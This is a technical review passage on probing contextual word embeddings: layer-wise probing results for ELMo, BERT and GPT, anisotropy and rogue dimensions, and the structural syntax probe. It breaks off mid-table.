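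This can explain only part of layer 2's deficit. The great-grandparent constituent depends little on the word itself (GloVe scores only 41.21), yet layer 2 still scores five points below layer 1 in predicting it. Also, one test compares distances while the other trains a classifier, so layer 2 may well arrange the senses of a word more neatly without being a better source of semantic information in general.

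### Where the other encoders peak

In the 4-layer LSTM, layer 1 is the best of the four contextual layers on 19 of the 21 scores. The exceptions are recognising names, where layer 4 is best, and detecting grammatical errors, where layer 2 is best. Liu and colleagues note that *Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Word Embeddings, with Applications to Zero-shot Dependency Parsing* (Schuster, Ram and colleagues, 2019) found the same advantage for the first layer in English dependency parsing.

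Transformers have no single best layer. The table shows which layer scores highest on each task, with the number of contextual layers in brackets:

| Task | LSTM (4) | ELMo transformer (6) | GPT (12) | BERT (12) | BERT (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 1 | 1 | 4, 5 | 6 | 13, 14 |
| Semantic tags | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| CCG supertags | 1 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Great-grandparent constituent | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
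| Semantic dependency labels | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Names | 4 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Event factuality | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9, 11 | 19 |
| Coreference | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 21 |

Semantic tags peak at the same layer as POS tags in every column, and below CCG supertags in all the transformers. This doesn't fit a rule that puts syntax in the lower layers and meaning in the upper ones, although semantic and POS tagging both label one word at a time, and semantic tags are partly a refinement of POS tags. The larger BERT comes closest to the rule, since factuality and coreference peak well above constituents. But those two tasks also tend to depend on more distant words, so either meaning or distance could explain their higher peaks.

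Liu and colleagues call a layer transferable if it does well across many tasks other than the one that trained the encoder. The first LSTM layer is so transferable that mixing in the others hardly helps. In the original ELMo, layer 1 alone beats a scalar mix of all three layers on 12 of the 21 scores and ties on one. In the ELMo transformer, the mix beats the best single layer on 15 of the 21, so useful information is evidently spread over several layers. For semantic dependency labels, the mix raises the score from 91.29 to 94.35, which removes about a third of the errors.

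The two LSTM layers of the original ELMo differ only modestly. Across nine tasks, layer 1 averages 79.05 and layer 2 averages 77.72, compared with 64.40 for layer 0. Both contextual layers encode a great deal of syntax and meaning, and the debate is about the difference of a point or two between them.

The top layer is rarely the best in newer models either. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly all the text-embedding tasks in its comparison. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

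### Two answers on coreference

Coreference had been the main evidence for meaning in the upper layers. When Peters and colleagues matched pronouns to nouns by the similarity of their vectors, the upper layers did best. Liu and colleagues tested two of the same networks, the 4-layer LSTM and the transformer, with a trained classifier and found almost the reverse:

| Encoder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mix |
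|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ELMo | 72.89 | 71.33 | 68.46 | – | – | – | – | 73.24 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 73.57 | 72.93 | 71.78 | 70.11 | 68.36 | – | – | 73.88 |
| ELMo transformer | 72.50 | 72.47 | 73.03 | 72.62 | 71.80 | 71.62 | 66.35 | 75.52 |

GloVe scores 72.96 on this test. Every contextual layer in both LSTMs scores lower, and the transformer's best layer matches GloVe. By this measure, ELMo's context does not help with coreference, and in the upper layers it hurts performance.

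One difference between the two tests is that the 2018 test used only pronouns whose nouns were in the same sentence. The later test covers coreferent expressions of all kinds from the same corpus, including names and ordinary nouns. When a text mentions a person again, it often repeats the name, and a classifier can recognise the repetition without context.

The two tests also differ in their wrong answers. For each true pair, Liu and colleagues made a false one by keeping the later word and replacing the earlier one with a random word from an expression that refers to something else. Half of the pairs are true, so guessing scores 50%. Many false pairs must be easy to reject, since the random word paired with "she" might be a company or a plural noun. In the similarity test, all the candidates match the pronoun in number, so knowing the words themselves is less useful.

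Finally, the measures differ. The classifier decides about each pair separately, with one set of weights for the whole corpus. The similarity test only ranks the candidates within a sentence. The classifier could have used similarity as well. If it gives every entry of $\mathbf{h}_1\odot\mathbf{h}_2$ the same weight, it computes the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\sum_i h_{1,i}\,h_{2,i}=\mathbf{h}_1\cdot\mathbf{h}_2$$

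But it would need one threshold that works for all sentences and, unlike the 2018 method, it cannot remove the similarity between words that merely share a phrase.

The falling scores don't show that the upper layers lose information about what pronouns refer to. This test depends heavily on word identity, and if that becomes harder to extract in the upper layers, the scores will fall even when a layer has gained something from context. The scalar mix gives some idea of how large such a gain might be, because it includes layer 0. The mix is only 0.35 points better than layer 0 alone in the original ELMo, but three points better in the transformer, which fits the transformer's lead in the pronoun test.

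The classifier can detect context when the encoder supplies enough of it. With the larger BERT, its score rises from 73.75 at layer 0 to 81.14 at layer 21. But BERT had the advantage of learning from continuous text instead of shuffled sentences. Edge probing, whose classifier had a hidden layer and received whole expressions, also found a larger benefit from context for ELMo. A linear classifier on single words probably misses some of the contextual information in the layers.

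In the similarity test, two words may have similar vectors just because similar words tend to surround them, since the top layer's vectors are used to predict neighbouring words. "It" as the subject of a verb would then resemble other subjects, and later pronouns often refer to the subject of a sentence. This would raise the score even if the network had not worked out what the pronoun refers to. Sorodoc and Gulordava found that language models learn the grammar of pronouns better than their reference, which makes this explanation more plausible, but neither coreference test can confirm it.

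Together, the tests support the claim that, within a sentence, the upper layers place a pronoun closer to the right noun than the lower layers do. The upper layers don't make coreference as a whole easier to read from ELMo.

### Testing each layer on word prediction

If the upper layers aren't generally better at meaning, they must be doing something else, and the obvious candidate is the task they were trained for. To check this, Liu and colleagues treated word prediction as another probing task. They froze the three ELMo variants and, for each layer $\ell$, trained new output classifiers to predict the next and the previous word:

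$$p_\ell(w\mid\mathbf{h}_\ell)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}_\ell+b_w)}{\sum_{v}\exp(\mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{h}_\ell+b_v)}$$

This function, called a softmax, turns the scores of all the words in the vocabulary into probabilities. The researchers trained the classifiers on 6.2 million words kept out of ELMo's training and measured their perplexity on another 1.6 million. A layer with lower perplexity contains more of the information needed for the network's own task, in a form the output layer can use.

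In the LSTMs, perplexity falls from each layer to the next, although layers 1 and 2 of the 4-layer network are almost equal. In the transformer, perplexity is lowest at the top layer, as expected, but rises and falls across the middle layers. Liu and colleagues also report that the layers that predict words better do worse on the linguistic tasks. They see this as a trade-off, because a vector has a fixed size and using more of it to predict the neighbouring words leaves less room for anything else. On this view, meaning appears in higher layers because "certain high-level semantic phenomena are incidentally useful" for prediction.

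Unlike a simple division between syntax and meaning, the trade-off explains why syntactic and semantic scores fall together in the LSTMs, but it fits the details less well. In the 4-layer LSTM, the score for great-grandparent constituents falls from 67.66 at layer 1 to 61.45 at layer 4, and three-quarters of that fall comes between layers 1 and 2, where prediction hardly improves. Between layers 3 and 4, prediction does improve, and so do some of the linguistic scores. Factuality rises from 70.66 to 72.59, and the test of whether two words have a semantic link rises from 84.44 to 85.81. These gains are compatible with the idea that prediction brings in some useful information, but they also show that prediction and linguistic scores can improve together from one layer to the next.

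More direct evidence of specialisation comes from Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained the same 6-layer transformer on the same text with different objectives, among them predicting the next word, filling in hidden words as BERT does, and translating. Then they measured how much each layer's vector reveals about the word at the input and the word to be predicted. To do this, they sorted about five million vectors into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between the word $W$ and the cluster $C$:

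$$I(W;C)=\sum_{w,c}p(w,c)\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is zero if the cluster says nothing about the word, and it grows as the cluster narrows down the possibilities.

In the next-word model, information about the current word declines from layer to layer, while information about the next word builds up. CCG supertags show the effect on syntax. Their left-hand part concerns words the model has already processed, and their right-hand part concerns words still to come. The lower layers accumulate information about the left-hand part, which fades higher up as information about the right-hand part replaces it. A probe for the complete supertag would register some of this shift as a loss of syntax, although the higher layers still encode the part used to predict the next word.

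The fill-in model's vectors instead lose some information about the word at first while gaining information about the context, then recover the word in the top two layers, where the model has to predict it. The translation encoder loses the least, because its top layer only passes information to the decoder and doesn't predict anything itself. This may explain why accuracy on semantic tags rose slightly up to the fourth and last layer of the translation encoders in the United Nations experiments, but fell from 94.18 to 91.90 in the 4-layer ELMo. All of these encoders are four-layer LSTMs, but only ELMo's top layer has to produce a word.

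Voita and colleagues found a steady progression in a transformer, which casts doubt on the irregular pattern in the ELMo transformer. The relearned output classifier may be partly to blame. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that a new output matrix for each layer takes much longer to train and often ends with a worse perplexity than their own method. They keep the model's original output matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and learn only a small translation from each layer to the last one. Leaving out a normalising step, the prediction from layer $\ell$ is:

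$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{A}_\ell\mathbf{h}_\ell+\mathbf{b}_\ell)\big)$$

For vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a new output matrix has 25.6 million entries, while $\mathbf{A}_\ell$ has about 262,000. Using this method, Belrose and colleagues found that successive layers of transformer language models predict the next word increasingly well. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same steady improvement in Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent networks.

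These models are much larger than ELMo and read only from left to right, so we can't infer from them what a better test would have found in the ELMo transformer. But they make it unlikely that steady improvement is unique to recurrent networks. The evidence that LSTMs and transformers differ in which layers transfer best is stronger, because it includes 21 scores per layer, but it too comes from only two LSTMs and a few transformers that differ in size, training text and objective.

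### What linear probes missed

A linear classifier on ELMo or BERT often did as well as systems built for a particular task. ELMo scored 75.44 at labelling preposition roles, compared with 66.89 for the best earlier system that used no pretrained contextual vectors. It fell far short on other tasks, scoring 82.85 at recognising names, where the earlier best was 91.38, and 29.37 at detecting grammatical errors, where the earlier best was 39.83. It scored only 38.72 at identifying the parts joined by "and".

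A low score can mean that the vector lacks the information or that a linear classifier can't extract it. To tell which, Liu and colleagues tried stronger probes on the original ELMo. One has a hidden layer of 1,024 units but still takes only one word's vector as input. Another runs a small left-to-right LSTM over the sentence's vectors before the linear classifier. Both have roughly a million parameters, the LSTM slightly fewer. A third probe, with a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and a hidden layer, gives a rough upper limit on the score.

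| Probe | Grammatical errors | Great-grandparent constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.37 | 67.50 |
| Hidden layer | 47.45 | 78.80 |
| LSTM, then linear | 48.90 | 84.96 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, then hidden layer | 48.34 | 90.38 |

For grammatical errors, adding a hidden layer to the classifier brings nearly all of the improvement. The researchers conclude that ELMo's vectors already contained the information and that the linear classifier was too simple to extract it. The same was true of names.

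For great-grandparent constituents, adding a hidden layer to the linear classifier removes about a third of its errors, and using an LSTM instead removes more than half. The hidden-layer and LSTM probes are about the same size, so the LSTM's advantage must come from reading other words' vectors. Conjunct identification showed the same pattern, with the strongest probe reaching 87.07. Liu and colleagues infer that pretraining had not captured the structure these two tasks require, because a probe had to learn it from the labels.

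That inference holds for the vector of a single word but is weaker for ELMo as a whole, because the LSTM probe may be using information that ELMo stored at other positions in the sentence. In "The dog on the sofa slept", for instance, the vectors for "dog" and "on" could contain part of the evidence that "sofa" is inside a larger noun phrase.

Adding one hidden layer to the linear probe raises its score by eleven points, about twice the gap between ELMo's two LSTM layers on the same task. So although the linear scores show that constituents are easier to extract from layer 1, layer 2 could contain much of the same information in a less accessible form. The stronger probes can't settle this, because the comparison between probes uses only the best layer for each.

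## How does a word's vector change with context from layer to layer?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how far the vector of a word such as "dog" moves when the sentence around it changes. It compared the vectors themselves, without a classifier or linguistic labels. A probe doesn't measure this movement directly, because it tests whether a classifier can extract one chosen label from a layer. The study covers the original ELMo and the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. GPT-2 is OpenAI's successor to GPT and also predicts each word from the words before it.

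The sentences came from sentence-similarity datasets, in which the same words recur in different settings. The word "dog", for example, appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on the road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh used only words that appeared in at least five different contexts.

### Three measures

Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. If word $w$ occurs $n$ times and has the vectors $\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_n$ in some layer, then:

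$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(\mathbf{h}_j,\mathbf{h}_k)$$

A static embedding scores 1, because its vector never changes. The lower the score, the more the vector depends on the sentence.

Intra-sentence similarity compares the words of one sentence with their average. For a sentence $s$ of $m$ words:

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\bar{\mathbf{s}},\mathbf{h}_i),\qquad \bar{\mathbf{s}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{h}_i$$

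Intra-sentence similarity helps distinguish two ways context can change a word's vector. If the vectors of all the words in a sentence move towards a common point, self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high. If each word's vector changes in its own way, both measures are low.

The third measure, maximum explainable variance, is meant to show how well one fixed vector could replace all the contextual vectors of a word. It stacks the word's vectors into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ and computes:

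$$\mathrm{MEV}(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The result is the share that lies along the best-fitting direction. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie on one line through the origin.

### Correcting for anisotropy

The meaning of a self-similarity of 0.95 depends on the average cosine between random words. If that average is 0, context hardly changes the word's vector. If it is 0.99, two occurrences of the same word are less alike than two unrelated words, so context must matter a great deal. The tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions, as in the second case, is called anisotropy.

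Ethayarajh therefore estimated a baseline $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, the average cosine between randomly chosen word occurrences $x$ and $y$, and subtracted it:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w)=\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w)-b_\ell,\qquad b_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\mathbf{h}_{x,\ell},\mathbf{h}_{y,\ell})\big]$$

The corrected scores in the two cases above are 0.95 and −0.04. Intra-sentence similarity has the same baseline. For explainable variance, the baseline is the share of variance that one direction explains in a random sample of words.

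Subtracting the baseline also limits how high a layer's score can be. The uncorrected self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so the corrected one cannot exceed $1-b_\ell$. With a baseline of 0.6 the highest possible score is 0.4, and with a baseline of 0.99 it is 0.01. A low corrected score can therefore mean that context changes the vectors a lot, or only that the baseline is high.

### What the three encoders showed

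The table summarises the cosine results. The last two rows are corrected for anisotropy.

| Cosine similarity between | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | About 0 at layer 0, higher above it | Generally rises, but layer 11 is well above layer 12 | About 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, almost 1 at layer 12 |
| Occurrences of the same word | 1 at layer 0, then falls | Falls with depth | Falls with depth, almost 0 at layer 12 |
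| Words of a sentence and their average | Rises in the upper layers | Generally falls, but stays above the baseline | About 0 in most layers |

In all three encoders, a word's vectors in different contexts become less alike from layer to layer, and Ethayarajh concludes that higher layers are more context-specific. The similarity scores are corrected for anisotropy by subtracting a baseline, the average similarity between the vectors of random words. ELMo's layer 0 is the only layer in the study without anisotropy. GPT-2's last layer has the most extreme result, but it is weak evidence for the conclusion because its baseline is almost 1, so the corrected score can't be far above 0. Part of the decline in ELMo and BERT may have the same cause, since their baselines also tend to rise with depth.

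The encoders differ most in how similar they make the vectors of words in the same sentence. In ELMo, these vectors become more alike in the upper layers. In BERT they become less alike, though they remain more alike than those of random words, and in GPT-2 they are no more alike than those of random words. ELMo's LSTMs pass memory from word to word, which may help explain why its vectors become more alike. But the encoders also differ in size, training text and objective, and Ethayarajh leaves the cause open.

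The vectors of function words vary more than those of almost any other words. Across ELMo's layers, "and", "of", "the", "to" and the possessive "'s" have the lowest self-similarity. These words don't have many distinct meanings, but they occur in every kind of sentence. Ethayarajh infers that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than the number of its senses, and that the encoders don't simply choose from a fixed list of sense vectors. This is compatible with ELMo's results on word sense disambiguation, because the vectors for one sense can vary a great deal and still be closer to each other than to the vectors for another sense.

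After correction, one direction explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors on average, in every layer of all three encoders. Without correction, the figure was still below 5% for ELMo and BERT, but about 30% for layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concludes that a static embedding would be a poor replacement for contextual vectors even in the best case.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the formula. For vectors of similar length, the explained share can't be much lower than their average cosine, because the direction of their mean accounts for that much. Random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 have an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more alike, so the formula should give at least 60%. The reported 30% would make sense if the calculation measured only how the vectors vary around their mean. In that case, we can infer little from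 the 5% about how well the mean would work as a static embedding.

Another experiment in the study suggests that a static vector can retain a good deal of useful information about a word. Ethayarajh took the first principal component of each word's contextual vectors (the direction that fits them best) as a static embedding and tested it on nine benchmarks of word similarity, analogies and categories. The vectors from ELMo's layer 1 beat GloVe on five benchmarks and tied on one, and the vectors from BERT's layer 1 beat GloVe on seven. ELMo's layer 1 also beat its layer 2 on seven of the nine. Some useful information about a word evidently stays the same across sentences and is easier to recover from the lower layer.

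### Context-specific does not mean semantic

Ethayarajh compares the finding that word vectors vary more with context in the upper layers with the probing result that upper LSTM layers are more specialised and transfer less well. Training could explain both, since a layer that must predict a neighbouring word needs information about the particular sentence. But a word's vector can change with the sentence for many reasons besides meaning, including grammar, the word's position and the likely next word.

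Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, offer a reason why function words vary so much. They used 200 groups of six sentences, where the sentences in each group share a structure but not a meaning. They looked up the nearest neighbours of "the", "of", the full stop and the comma in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The neighbours tended to come from sentences with the same structure. This happened less often after they removed the directions in which the vectors varied most. So at least some of the context in the vector of "the" is syntactic.

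They also tested verbs with several meanings, using the sense labels in SemCor. The table gives the average distance between two occurrences of the same verb. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Encoder | Same tense, same meaning | Same tense, different meaning | Different tense, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.82 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
| BERT | 13.44 | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| RoBERTa | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.86 |

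In all three encoders, a change of tense moves a verb's vector further than a change of meaning. Some of this distance comes from the word itself, because changing the tense usually changes the word's form, such as from "runs" to "ran". When Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the dominant directions, the order reversed. In BERT, occurrences with a different meaning were then 10.50 apart, and those with a different tense 10.32. The original vectors therefore already contained information about meaning.

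A similar effect could lie behind the lower score of ELMo's layer 1 in the word sense test, which also compared distances between vectors.

### A few numbers can dominate the cosine

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each of the $d$ numbers, or dimensions, in the vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to calculate how much each dimension contributes to anisotropy. They sampled 500,000 word pairs from Wikipedia articles and compared static embeddings with four 768-dimensional transformers, including XLNet.

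| Vectors | Average cosine of random words | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.10 | 10.5% | 29.6% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In these transformer layers, nearly all of the anisotropy comes from one to three dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel call "rogue dimensions". In XLNet's last layer, the largest of them averages 180, while the others average about −0.08.

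A dimension with the same large value for every word would raise all the cosines without much affecting which pairs are most alike. To test for this, the researchers deleted the largest dimensions and compared the new cosines with the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, after one deletion, the other 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the remaining dimensions explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. In the early layers of most models, the deletions made little difference. The cosines in the upper layers therefore depend mostly on a few dimensions, which react strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting those dimensions to zero hardly changed the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet but affected BERT's more.

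Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five largest dimensions. The average cosine similarity between random words did not exceed 0.25 in any layer. Occurrences of the same word remained clearly more alike than random words in every layer, including the last layer of GPT-2. Words in the same sentence became steadily more alike with depth in every model they tested. The contrast between ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 therefore seems to come largely from a few unusual dimensions, and without them the transformers behave as ELMo did in the original study. The vectors still depend on context, but the upper layers no longer appear to have almost lost the word's identity.

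Instead of deleting dimensions, one can standardise them. For each dimension, this means subtracting the mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After this step, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. The upper layers did about as well as the middle ones, or better, whereas with the original cosines agreement had seemed to drop sharply towards the top. This doesn't undermine the differences that linear probes found between layers, because a linear classifier can make the same adjustment.

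Timkey and van Schijndel didn't test ELMo, so we don't know whether a few dimensions also dominate ELMo's cosine similarities. Either way, layer 0 certainly differs from the layers above it, but the difference between layers 1 and 2 is less certain.

### A narrow cone or separate clusters?

Vectors can have a high average cosine because they are far from the origin, although researchers often describe such anisotropic vectors as lying in a narrow cone. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to both, raises their cosine to 0.9 without changing the distance between them.

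For this reason, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that the average cosine doesn't measure isotropy, which they define as equal variance in every direction around the mean. Their own measure first finds perpendicular axes that follow the data and computes the variance $\lambda_i$ along each of the $n$ axes. It simplifies to:

$$k=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

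Here $k$ is roughly the number of dimensions that the vectors use evenly. The score is 0 when all the variance lies along one axis ($k = 1$) and 1 when the variance is the same along every axis.

GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT all scored below 0.18, so their vectors use only a small part of the available space. But Rudman and colleagues found no significant decrease in the score from the lower layers to the upper ones. This can happen even if the average cosine increases, because the vectors can move away from the origin without becoming more unevenly spread. Rudman and colleagues sampled 250,000 pairs to estimate the average cosine, and they warn that earlier studies used as few as 1,000.

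Another possibility is that the vectors form clusters. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found separate clusters in the vectors of models such as BERT and argued that isotropy exists once one accounts for them. Rajaee and Pilehvar confirmed this only in part. They divided the vectors into 20 clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean, and measured isotropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa, but stayed near 0 for GPT-2.

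They suspect that the disagreement about GPT-2 comes from using cosines. After centring, GPT-2's vectors stretch out along a line in both directions. Pairs on the same side of the origin have a cosine near 1 and pairs on opposite sides have a cosine near −1, so the average is about 0, as it would be if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions.

Some anisotropy may even be useful. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) shows that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters and conflicts with the aims of linear classification. If nouns and verbs form separate groups, which a linear probe can easily distinguish, the vectors can't also be spread evenly in every direction.

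### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

An early explanation attributed this to rare words. At each position, training raises the probability of the correct word and lowers that of all the others. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so training keeps pushing its vector in much the same direction, away from the other words' vectors.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this explanation on models that should suffer less from rare words. Transformers that read letters or bytes were also strongly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predict letters or bytes seemed even more so. In speech transformers, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Of the four image transformers, two were clearly anisotropic in some layers, one had a low average cosine throughout, and one seemed isotropic.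 Most convolutional networks for images were isotropic.

Godey and colleagues also found that an untrained transformer layer makes its output vectors slightly more alike than its inputs. During the training of BERT, the average query and the average key drifted in the same or opposite directions. This drift makes the products of queries and keys larger and lets attention concentrate on a few words. They conclude that anisotropy comes from self-attention itself.

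But Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models in Pythia, a family of transformer language models, are isotropic. They attribute this to the way training adjusts the final normalising step. Self-attention may therefore encourage anisotropy, but it doesn't always produce it. Anisotropy can also arise without self-attention, as it does in ELMo's LSTM layers.

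More recent work again points to word frequency. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed the input vectors of individual words through training. In Pythia and another family of next-word models, the vectors of frequent words varied less. The correlation between log frequency and distance from the average position was about −0.5. In two models that fill in hidden words, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues argue that the concentration of frequent words hides some of the structure in the vectors, while training strengthens a few dominant directions.

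Model size and training settings also affect how the vectors are spread out. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors crowd together less in larger models of the same family. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) shows that the effective number of dimensions depends strongly on batch size (the number of examples per training step) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Larger batches consistently increased the effective number of dimensions but did not reliably improve performance. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the input vectors of six recent large models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model. Because of such differences, anisotropy is a poor guide to how much a model knows about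 language.

Anisotropy doesn't always increase towards the top layer, either. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites a study by Razzhigaev and colleagues in which it peaks in the middle layers of models that predict the next word. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in Meta's Llama models the average cosine jumps at the second layer, falls again, stays fairly stable through the middle and usually rises towards the end. The same study also tested versions of Llama modified so that each word could draw on the words after it. In some of these versions, the vectors of words in the same sentence grew more alike in the deeper layers, as they do in ELMo.

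## Do the vectors encode syntax trees?

A part-of-speech probe classifies one word at a time, and edge probing labels spans that the researcher has already marked. Blevins and colleagues tested separately whether each pair of words was linked, and Peters and colleagues built their phrase trees from separate predictions for each span. An encoder could do well on all of these tests even if its vectors didn't together encode one structure for the whole sentence.

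Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed a stricter test in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It checks whether the distances between a sentence's word vectors match the distances between the words in its dependency tree.

### Distances and depths

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the same work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. A language model that represents this structure can predict that the story will continue with a chef who needs food rather than an empty store.

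A full list of these distances determines the tree, because any two words at distance 1 have a link. But a word's vector also contains much besides syntax, so the distances between the original vectors need not match the tree. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that turns each vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a new vector $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{h}$, and measures the squared distance between the new vectors:

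$$d_B(w_i,w_j)^2=\lVert\mathbf{B}(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\rVert^2$$

Training makes these values as close as possible to the true tree distances $d_T$ in a corpus of parsed sentences:

$$\min_{\mathbf{B}}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(w_i,w_j)^2\,\big|$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences, which contain many pairs of words, from dominating. The same matrix has to work for every sentence.

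Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. A second probe, with its own matrix $\mathbf{C}$, predicts each word's depth, which is its number of links from the root of the tree:

$$\min_{\mathbf{C}}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\big|\,\mathrm{depth}(w_i)-\lVert\mathbf{C}\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2\,\big|$$

Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other.

### A five-word example

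In "The dog chased cats yesterday", the root is "chased". "Dog", "cats" and "yesterday" depend on it directly, and "The" depends on "dog". The table gives the true distance for each pair of words and, in brackets, a made-up example of what a fairly good probe might predict.

| | dog | chased | cats | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 (0.8) | 2 (1.9) | 3 (2.8) | 3 (3.2) |
| dog | – | 1 (1.1) | 2 (2.2) | 2 (2.3) |
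| chased | – | – | 1 (0.9) | 1 (1.3) |
| cats | – | – | – | 2 (1.6) |

To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from the smallest predicted distance to the largest and link each pair unless a path already connects the two words. In this example, the procedure links "The" with "dog" (0.8), "chased" with "cats" (0.9), "dog" with "chased" (1.1) and "chased" with "yesterday" (1.3). These four links connect all five words, and all four are correct.

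If the prediction for "cats" and "yesterday" had been 1.2 instead of 1.6, the procedure would have linked those two words and left out the link between "chased" and "yesterday". Three of the four links would then be right, which gives an undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) of 75%. Linking each word to the next one would also score 75% on this sentence, so the probe needs a baseline.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason. If ordinary distances matched distances in the tree, "chased" would lie exactly halfway between "dog" and "cats", since it is 1 from each and they are 2 apart. It would also lie halfway between "dog" and "yesterday". "Cats" and "yesterday" would then be at the same point, although they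 should be 2 apart.

Squared distances avoid this problem. Put the root at the origin and place every other word one unit from the word it depends on, each time in a new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones:

| Word | Position | Squared length (depth) |
|---|---|---|
| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cats | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| yesterday | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |

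By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is the number of steps between them in the tree. For "The" and "cats" it is $1^2+1^2+1^2=3$. Any tree with $n$ words fits into $n-1$ dimensions this way. Coenen and colleagues add that a network could use random directions, because in a space with many dimensions these are nearly at right angles.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. They used a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words, about seven times as many as the original ELMo. The table gives the UUAS, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and how often the depth probe found the root.

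| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found |
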